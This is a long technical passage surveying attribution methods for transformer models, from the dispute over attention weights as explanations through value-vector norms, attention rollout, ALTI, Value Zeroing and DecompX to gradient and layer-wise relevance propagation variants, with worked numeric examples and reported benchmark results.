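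Caraker and colleagues analyse gradient-boosted decision trees, Lasso (a linear regression that pushes many coefficients to zero), random forests and neural networks. Boosted trees can overweight whichever of two correlated features they use first. By their formula, a correlation of 0.8 inflates that feature's importance relative to the other's by a factor of about 2.8. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable.

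Little of this transfers directly to heatmaps. The rankings are global, meaning they describe a feature's importance to the whole model, whereas a heatmap scores the tokens of one text. Training a large language model 25 times is also impractical for nearly everyone, although fine-tuning BERT 25 times is not. The underlying point still applies to text, where many words tend to occur together. Two fine-tuned copies of BERT might classify film reviews equally well, with one relying on "superb" and the other on "acting". Their heatmaps ought to differ, because an attribution method that gave both copies the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

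## Derivations from the architecture: what attention weights leave out

Two copies of BERT that rely on different words also move different information between positions on the way to [CLS]. Some attribution methods follow this movement forward through the layers. Attention weights are the most convenient signal for these methods because the model already computes them. Attention heatmaps were common long before 2019, when several researchers tested whether tokens with large weights matter for the output.

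### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for attention weights to explain a prediction. The weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, not a transformer. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged those vectors into one.

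Jain and Wallace measured the correlations with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention weights had a mean τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, their τ with gradients was only about 0.1. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, τ with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the disagreement arises before the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "superb" already contains information about other words, so the attention weight on that vector does not apply to "superb" alone.

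To test the second condition, they kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, attention fell mainly on "waste", but they found other weights that fell mainly on "was" and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the test sets, they often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. One exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where moving attention away from a few telling words did change the model's predictions of diabetes.

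Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard and tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers had recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders or no encoder, so they were not transformers either. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, for between 84% and 90% of texts, neither zeroing the weight of the top-weighted sentence nor zeroing that of a random one changed the predicted class.

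They also erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better than ranking by the weights themselves. The gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result.

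Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without requiring that a model's parameters could compute them, so perhaps no single model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models, again BiLSTMs, to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible.

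They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they made all attention weights equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) for separating world news from business news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news tasks because attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not need it.

The adversarial models turned out to exist. On IMDB, one of them scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, although the divergence between the two models' weights was 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But its weights were poor guides for a simple network that sees each word without context. That network scored 0.905 when it used the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. (On one of the four tasks, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the adversary's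 weights were just as good.)

The guide experiment shows that the original weights pick out words that carry sentiment, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, as faithfulness requires. The adversarial model is also weak evidence against attention, because it is a different model and its correct heatmap may be different. Jain and Wallace's shuffling is more relevant because it changes only the attention weights. It shows that the output often depends little on them, perhaps because the encoder has already spread the information that determines the output across many positions.

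These results may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train such adversaries for question answering and sentence-pair inference did not produce clearly different weights. Pruthi and colleagues, however, trained models to display misleading attention with little loss of accuracy.

Despite the dispute, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the top-weighted sentences and seeing how the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports less encouraging results for language models told not to use a certain word. When a model was strongly inclined to use the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011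 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so the weights did not distinguish success from failure.

*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure importance. One answer is that attention weights are only part of what a transformer passes forward, and a method can also use the other parts.

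### Different weights, same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined the same question in BERT, and proved that alternative weights can exist rather than searching for them. Suppose a head's value vectors are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 2, so the rest of the model's computation is the same whichever weights the head used.

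When a text is long enough (at least 66 tokens in BERT-base), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output. For a text of $n$ tokens, a position has $n$ weights in each head, and they must sum to 1. Keeping the head's output fixed adds at most one linear constraint for each dimension of the value vectors, which have 64 dimensions in BERT-base. The weights can therefore vary in at least $n - 65$ independent directions without changing the output. Softmax makes every weight positive, so small enough changes in these directions keep them all positive.

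Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the attention weights that does not affect the output and call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention correlated less with the raw weights as the passages grew longer. Heads in BERT's middle layers put a lot of raw weight on [SEP], but effective attention had no such peak.

The film review has only eleven positions, too few for the theorem to apply. The theorem also doesn't make the weights arbitrary, because the queries and keys determine them uniquely. It means only that, in a long text, the size of a weight in a heatmap need not correspond to the size of any effect.

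### Value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the product. Write $f(x_j)$ for the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The head's output at position $i$ is then a plain sum, and the length (norm) of each term is that token's contribution:

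$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose [CLS] gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and "superb" a weight of 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Then [SEP] contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "superb" contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is more than twice as much despite its much smaller weight.

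BERT regularly does something like this. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. Clark and colleagues had earlier guessed that a head attends to [SEP] when there is no useful information for it to gather, and the short vectors support this. BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas word frequency had almost no relation to the attention weights.

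In a second experiment, they trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word with its German source. Judged against human alignments, the best layer's error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with vector lengths. The average error rate across all layers fell from 68.5% to 60.4%. This is a real gain, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject agreement with human answers as proof of faithfulness. The equation itself is a stronger reason to include the value vectors, because the model adds up the products of the weights and those vectors, not the weights alone.

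### The residual connection and layer normalization

After attention, the model adds the position's earlier vector and normalizes the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extend the sum to cover both steps. The residual connection adds one more term, from the position itself. Layer normalization splits as well: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every term gets divided by the same standard deviation $s$:

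$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the entries of $y_j$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The split is exact if $s$ is fixed at its value for the full input.

With this decomposition they compute a mixing ratio. It takes the length of everything that came from other positions and divides it by that length plus the length of what came from the position itself. For BERT-base on Wikipedia, the average depends heavily on which signals the calculation includes:

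| Signals included | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights, with the residual assumed to count as much as attention | 48.6% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalization | 18.8% |

By this measure, BERT keeps an average of about four fifths of a position's content in each layer, although the attention weights alone would suggest that it replaces nearly all of it. The share replaced varies widely, from 1.3% to 61.3%. Results for RoBERTa, a similar model, were nearly the same. The low average share replaced may also explain why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns with little harm to performance.

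However, a part that contributes little to a vector's length can still decide the label. The embedding at [CLS] is the same for every film review, so whatever distinguishes a positive review from a negative one at that position must have arrived through attention. This is true even if attention supplies only a fifth of the vector's length there.

### The feed-forward block

Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward block, which is harder to split because its activation function is not linear. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) includes it. The method keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries these vectors through the model. At the activation function, it computes the ratio of output to input for each coordinate and multiplies every token's part of that coordinate by the ratio.

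If a ReLU unit (BERT uses a smoothed version) receives 3 from "superb" and −1 from "thin", its input and output are both 2. The ratio of output to input is 1, so both parts pass through unchanged. If "thin" supplies −4 instead, the input is −1, the output is 0 and both parts become 0, although the output would have been 3 without "thin". The parts still add up to the right total, but they don't show that "thin" switched the unit off. Gradient times input fails in much the same way where $\min(x, 1)$ is flat.

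### From one layer to twelve

A decomposition of one layer relates its output to its input, but from the second layer on, the input at each position already mixes information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT with a method they call hidden token attribution, which takes the gradient of a hidden vector, rather than of the model's output, with respect to each input token. A token's share is the length of its gradient divided by the sum of all the gradients' lengths. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own. So a large weight on the position of "superb" in layer 10 is only partly attention to the word "superb".

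Part of the difference between these figures and a mixing ratio of 18.8% comes from how the contributions are added up. Suppose a position's own token contributes a vector of length 1, and 57 other tokens contribute vectors of length 0.04 at right angles to one another. Adding up the lengths, as hidden token attribution does with its gradients, gives the other tokens a total of 2.28 and the position's own token a share of 30%. Adding up the vectors first, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, gives the other tokens a joint length of only 0.30 and a mixing ratio of 23%. Brunner and colleagues also found that a position's word stays recognizable, since a learned linear map recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors.

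Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tracks the mixing by multiplying one matrix per layer. It averages the weights over the heads and assumes that the residual connection counts exactly as much as attention. In matrix terms, it replaces the weights $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for each position keeping its own content. Take two tokens and two layers with the same weights:

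$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.5A + 0.5I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

After two layers, rollout attributes 68% of the first position to the first token. The path that stays at the first position contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the path through the second position contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

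With twelve such layers the result is 0.501 and 0.499, so the heatmap shows almost no difference between the two tokens. Less symmetrical weights would not give equal scores, but repeated multiplication still tends to make the rows alike, so every position appears to draw on the same tokens in the same proportions. In decoder-only models, credit instead accumulates on the first token, because the first position can attend only to itself. If the second of two positions divides its attention equally between them, its own token keeps 75% of its credit in each layer. After twelve layers it keeps 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first token, regardless of the text.

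Rollout also can't represent cancellation. If a token reaches [CLS] by two routes that carry opposite vectors, the vectors sum to zero in the model, but rollout adds two positive shares. It also weights attention and the residual equally, which corresponds to the 48.6% in the table, far above the measured 18.8%.

Two later methods replace the weights with better measurements for each layer and can then multiply the layers in the same way. ALTI, which Ferrando designed with two colleagues in 2022, starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' split of the attention block. It asks how close each token's part comes to the whole output vector. If $y_i$ is the output at position $i$ and $T_i(x_j)$ is the part from position $j$, the score is

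$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and each position's scores are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, let the parts (4, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to an output of (3, 0). By length, they would get 80% and 20%. In ALTI, the first part lies at a distance of 1 from the output and scores 3 − 1 = 2. The second lies at a distance of 4, and 3 − 4 is negative, so it scores 0. ALTI thus takes account of direction, which a length ignores. The price is that a token which pulls against the output looks the same as a token that does nothing.

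Value Zeroing, from Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), recomputes a layer's output instead of decomposing it. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of the layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The score at each position is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors, which depends only on the angle between them. Because the method recomputes the whole layer, it covers the feed-forward block without a rule for splitting an activation function. For a whole text it needs about as much computation as leave-one-out, since it must recompute each layer once per token. It misses part of a token's influence on its own position, because the residual connection still carries that position's earlier content.

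DecompX doesn't need to multiply matrices, because it keeps the tokens' parts separate from layer to layer. Two opposite vectors from the same token can then cancel, as they do in the model. But keeping the parts separate takes a lot of memory. The film review needs 11 × 11 = 121 vectors per layer, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens would need 100 million, or about half that in a decoder-only model.

### Which label the scores explain

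Rollout, ALTI and Value Zeroing describe how the vector at [CLS] is formed. They stop before the classifier turns that vector into logits, so they produce the same heatmap for "positive" as for "negative". Their scores are also never negative. The same goes for vector lengths and hidden token attribution.

DecompX goes one step further by scoring each token with the dot product of its part of the [CLS] vector and a label's row in the classifier's matrix. Suppose the part from "superb" is (2, 0), the part from "thin" is (0, 3), and the row for "positive" is (1, −0.5). Ranking by length puts "thin" first, with a length of 3 against 2. The dot products are 2 for "superb" and −1.5 for "thin", so "superb" supports the label more strongly than "thin" opposes it. If the row for "negative" is (−1, 0.5), both signs flip for that label. Other methods account for the target label by combining attention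 with gradients.

Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in the standard faithfulness tests. These tests generally remove or mask the top-scored tokens and measure how the prediction changes, so the claim depends on how well the model handles text with missing or masked tokens.

### The weights as a cause

All of the forward methods after rollout take the attention weights as given and measure what passes through them, but tokens also determine the weights. In the earlier example, [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and contributes 0.09, while "superb" has a weight of 0.1 and contributes 0.2. Deleting [SEP] leaves "superb" as the only token, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 and its contribution rises from 0.2 to 2.

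In this head, [SEP] contributes almost nothing to the output but makes the contribution of "superb" ten times smaller. Vector lengths don't measure this effect. Neither does Value Zeroing, by design, since the token with the zeroed value keeps its attention weight, nor DecompX, which multiplies the parts by attention weights that it doesn't explain. Ordinary words can have the same kind of effect. If "not" makes a later head attend to "bad" rather than to "acting", a forward decomposition credits "bad" with what the head collected and gives "not" no credit for redirecting the head's attention.

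## Derivations from the architecture: sending the prediction back through the layers

Unlike forward decompositions, gradients can credit a word such as "not" for redirecting a head's attention, because backpropagation runs from one chosen target back through every operation in the model, including the softmax that produces the attention weights. One pass covers the whole text. But gradient times input gives badly wrong results at two components, layer normalization and attention, so several groups have changed the rules of the backward pass.

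### Layer normalization cancels the scores

Layer normalization divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so doubling the vector changes nothing. Let $x$ be a vector that affects the target $f$ only through a normalization. Then

$$f(cx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

$$\sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = \frac{d}{dc} f(cx)\Big|_{c=1} = 0$$

The left side of the second line is gradient times input, summed over the vector, and it is zero whatever the vector contains. BERT normalizes each embedding before the first layer, so gradient times input on the full embedding gives every token in the film review a score of zero. The word's part of the embedding has a non-zero score on its own, but the position and sentence parts together have a score of the same size and opposite sign. In models that normalize before each block, the residual connection bypasses the normalization,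 so the cancellation is exact only at the last normalization, just before the output matrix.

Real models add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the normalization then preserves a share of $\varepsilon / (\varepsilon + \text{variance})$ of the total. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, that share is about 0.001%.

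A small example shows where the rest goes. Suppose the normalization skips subtracting the mean, as Llama's does, and divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5. The target is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. Gradient times input gives the first input coordinate a score of 0.384 and the second −0.384. The second coordinate affects the target only by making the vector longer, and this effect cancels the first coordinate's contribution. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the target.

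### Attention that two tokens share

In an attention head, write $s_j$ for the raw score of token $j$ before the softmax, $a_j$ for its attention weight, $v_j$ for its value vector and $o$ for the head's output. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

Raising a token's attention score moves the output $o$ towards that token's value vector $v_j$. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "excellent", which have the same value vector and each get half the attention. The output already equals that vector, so $v_j - o$ is zero for both words. The gradient with respect to their scores is therefore also zero, even though the whole output comes from these two words.

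Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. If one word's score drops, the softmax moves its weight to the other word and the output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores drop. They compare this to a firing squad with two soldiers, where holding back either one doesn't save the prisoner, so both look innocent. Leave-one-out has the same problem. The two words keep their credit for supplying the value vectors but lose their credit for attracting the attention. A word such as "not", which acts by steering a later head, has only the second kind of credit.

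Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds the team chose to get a manageable set of cases, so they don't show how much self-repair distorts a typical heatmap. Within that set, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone.

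Gradient times input can also assign an attention head's inputs a total larger than the head's output. Suppose [CLS] attends to two tokens, "superb" with a raw score of 1 and a value of 1, and "thin" with a raw score of −1 and a value of 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88. If the head adds no constant terms, gradient times input distributes a total of 1.30. The excess of 0.42 is twice the covariance between the scores and the values. Ali and colleagues derive this formula for the general case. Tokens with high scores often have large values too, because both come from the same vector, so the total usually exceeds or falls short of the output.

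### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to score the pixels of images. The relevance of the output is the target's value. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, and the total has to stay the same:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

This conservation rule is completeness imposed at every layer, with zero as the reference. For a linear layer, the usual rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, then

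$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\, R_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they get 8 and −2. The shares become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9 and no $\varepsilon$, the inputs get 40 times and −39 times the unit's relevance. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 halves both figures, but half of the unit's relevance then disappears. Conservation is therefore only approximate in practice.

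At an activation function, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left this rule out and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. Without this rule, the ordinary gradient inflates the relevance by 29% when the input to BERT's activation function is 1, because the function's output there is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08.

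Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input also passes relevance back through the layers. An input's share of a unit's relevance is the unit's derivative with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's value and divided by the unit's value. For a linear layer without constant terms, this is the LRP rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. One can therefore start from gradient times input, check whether each component changes the total relevance, and replace the rule only in those that do. The result is still implemented as one backward pass with altered derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes its scores for transformer forecasting models this way.

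### Frozen attention and frozen normalization

The first adaptations did not carry relevance all the way to the tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP only as far as the attention heads, to find out which ones matter. Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined LRP with attention rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They weight each layer's attention map by its relevance to the chosen label, then multiply the maps across layers. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps the multiplication but first restricts the relevance to heads it identifies as important. Both methods give different heatmaps for different labels, which plain rollout can't do. But multiplying many maps still tends to blur the differences between tokens, and the final scores need not add up to the target.

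Ali and colleagues trace the prediction back to the embeddings and repair the two faulty components by treating part of each as a constant. In layer normalization, they hold the divisor at its value for the actual input, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in their forward decomposition. In attention, they hold the weights constant, so each head becomes a linear map from value vectors to outputs and the ordinary LRP rule applies. Each constant requires one extra instruction in the code, and the backward pass is at least as fast as before.

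In the example of "superb" and "thin", "superb" gets 0.88 and everything else gets zero, so the total is right. But queries and keys get no relevance, so "not" again gets no credit for steering attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this method CP-LRP.

### Relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restore the missing path. Where two computed quantities multiply, each gets half of the relevance. An attention head multiplies weights by value vectors, so half goes to the values and half to the weights. The relevance $R_{a_j}$ of the weights then passes through the softmax to the raw scores:

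$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

The formula comes from approximating the softmax by a linear function around the actual scores. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so its share is again split equally between the two.

Halving corrects double counting, as an example from Edin and colleagues shows. Let $x = 3$, $q = 4x = 12$ and $k = 5x = 15$, so that $qk = 180$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the effect of $x$ once through $q$ and once through $k$.

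Here are the scores for the small attention head under each method. Leave-one-out removes one of the head's two tokens, so the other token gets all the attention.

| Method | "superb" | "thin" | [CLS] (its query) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| CP-LRP | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| AttnLRP | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.88 | −0.12 | – | 0.76 |

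In this head, AttnLRP's rules lose more than a third of the relevance, although You et al. describe them as locally conservative. The product rule conserves relevance, but the softmax rule receives 0.44 and passes on only 0.10. The rest goes to the constant term of the linear approximation, which belongs to no token. If both raw scores were zero, none of the relevance sent to the weights would reach the tokens.

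The two methods also disagree about the sign of "thin". AttnLRP in effect compares the token's raw score of −1 with a score of zero, which would have drawn more attention away from "superb", so it counts "thin" in favour of the output. Leave-one-out compares the input with one that lacks the token, where "superb" would have had all the attention, so it counts "thin" against the output. Both signs are correct for the reference each method uses, but leave-one-out is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a word supports the label.

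Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

### A softer softmax against self-repair

AttnLRP does not solve the problem of self-repair. When two words have equal values and equal shares of the attention, its softmax rule passes on zero relevance, just as the gradient is zero. Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), addresses this. On the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax after dividing all raw scores by 2, which makes the weights more even. It also holds the divisor in layer normalization constant and halves gradients at products.

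If three tokens have raw attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the third token normally gets 0.3% of the attention. The output is then almost exactly 1, and the gradients for the first two scores are close to zero. Dividing the scores by 2 raises the third token's share to 3.9% and makes those gradients more than five times as large. This imitates the effect of lowering the first two scores together, which would shift attention to the third token and change the output because that token has a different value.

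Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven language models and six text datasets. They measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output after removing the top-scored tokens, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those tokens. GIM did best in most combinations, but its lead over AttnLRP was usually small. On yes/no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.69 and AttnLRP's was 0.66.

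They also removed GIM's changes one at a time. On the same questions with Llama-3.2-3B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.49 without the fixed divisor and to 0.47 without the halving. Without the softer softmax it stayed at 0.72, and sufficiency got only slightly worse. The softer softmax helped much more in a few other cases, such as hate speech with Qwen-2.5-3B. Self-repair is real, but correcting for it with the softer softmax seems to matter less for token scores than the two older changes do.

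Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they found the softer softmax by trial and error. It assumes that any change to the input affects all the competing scores together, which won't always be true. They also call the halving an oversimplification, because a change to one component may affect the query much more than the key.

### Relevance for positions, and rules for every operation

Word order also affects the output. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP assign no relevance to the model's encoding of position. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, and LRP's ordinary rule for sums can divide the relevance between them. Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish and colleagues therefore add position as a separate input at every layer and give the rotations half of the relevance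 that reaches the queries and keys. Their method, PA-LRP, uses AttnLRP's rules for everything else.

Bakish and colleagues support it with a constructed model in which attention depends only on distance and every token has the same constant value vector. They call existing LRP rules unfaithful here because the rules give every token a score of zero. But the model's output is the same for every text of a given length, so zero is the right score for the words. The example is a good argument for scoring positions separately, but a poor one for adding position relevance to the score of whichever word stands there, as PA-LRP does in its final step. That step also discards negative contributions, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the target, even though the underlying rules were designed to conserve relevance.

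The measured gains are modest. One test adds tokens in order of relevance, and higher scores are better. On Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on IMDB, PA-LRP scored 0.796, AttnLRP 0.779 and position relevance alone 0.771. For next-token prediction with Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 0.559 to 0.562. For a small Llama model, the full method lowered the error by 39%. The 51% reduction that Bakish and colleagues report for that model came, by their own results, from position relevance alone.

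LRP software usually needs a special version of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which attaches a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix product. With 47 such rules, it covers 99.92% of the operations in 15 quite different models. The main difficulty is that the LRP rule for an addition depends on the inputs, which gradient software doesn't store because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore waits to divide the relevance at an addition until it can reconstruct the inputs from further back in the model. On a vision transformer, it matched AttnLRP's faithfulness and ran about 60% faster, but used more memory.

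The methods differ mainly in three rules:

| Method | Softmax | Products | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Ordinary gradient | Full credit to each factor | Ordinary gradient |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's rollout | Stops at the attention weights | Weights each attention map by its relevance | No term in the rollout |
| CP-LRP | Skips it | All relevance to the value vectors | Fixed divisor |
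| AttnLRP | Linear approximation around the actual scores | Half to each factor | Passes relevance through unchanged |
| GIM | Gradient of a softer softmax | Half the gradient to each factor | Fixed divisor |
| PA-LRP | Same as AttnLRP | Same as AttnLRP, plus a share for position rotations | Same as AttnLRP |
| DynamicLRP | AttnLRP's rule for Flan-T5, none for a vision transformer | AttnLRP's rule for Flan-T5; for a vision transformer, only through the final product in attention | A rule for the whole operation |

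### How well LRP predicts deletion

You et al. tested whether LRP can serve as a substitute for leave-one-out that takes less compute. Their first result is that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, because the scores depend on the order of multiplication even though the output does not. For example, $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is 24 when the values are 2, 3 and 4. If a program computes this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns half of the 24 to $x_3$ and splits the other half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, for scores of 6, 6 and 12. If the program computes it as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

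To see the effect in a trained network, they built a one-layer attention model without a softmax, trained it to recognize handwritten digits, and ran it with two orders of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79, and in both versions their correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the problem arises in BERT or Llama.

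The second result concerns the softmax path. You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on two sets of film reviews, SST with short sentences and IMDB with full-length reviews. They computed leave-one-out by hiding one token at a time from the attention heads, and correlated its scores with those of other methods:

| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
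| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, ignoring the softmax path more than doubles the agreement. The improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones. You et al. suspect that the linear approximation explains the difference, because it describes small changes in the raw scores, whereas removing a token is a large change. On IMDB, the two methods are nearly tied, so the evidence for leaving out the softmax path comes from one dataset and one model.

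The near-zero results for Integrated Gradients should be read with caution, because You et al. rescaled each heatmap to sum to 1. When a heatmap's scores have a negative sum, dividing by that sum reverses every sign. For a method with many negative scores, this alone could push the average correlation towards zero.

### Conservation, invariance and deletion in conflict

The product of 2, 3 and 4 also shows why no single fix can satisfy everyone. As with "not" and "bad", the effects of deletion add up to too much. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24, for a total of 72, but conservation allows only 24. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, with zeros as the reference, give each factor 8. These scores satisfy both conservation and implementation invariance, but each is only a third of the effect of deleting that factor.

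LRP is not implementation invariant because it changes the chain rule. The chain rule guarantees that a function's gradients are the same however the function is written, but a rule that divides relevance one operation at a time has no such guarantee. For example, in an attention head that computes $x_1 x_2$, CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the factor used as the value and none to the factor used as the attention weight, although the function is symmetric in the two. As with DeepLIFT, this is a defect for someone auditing the model's behaviour but not necessarily for someone studying its computation.

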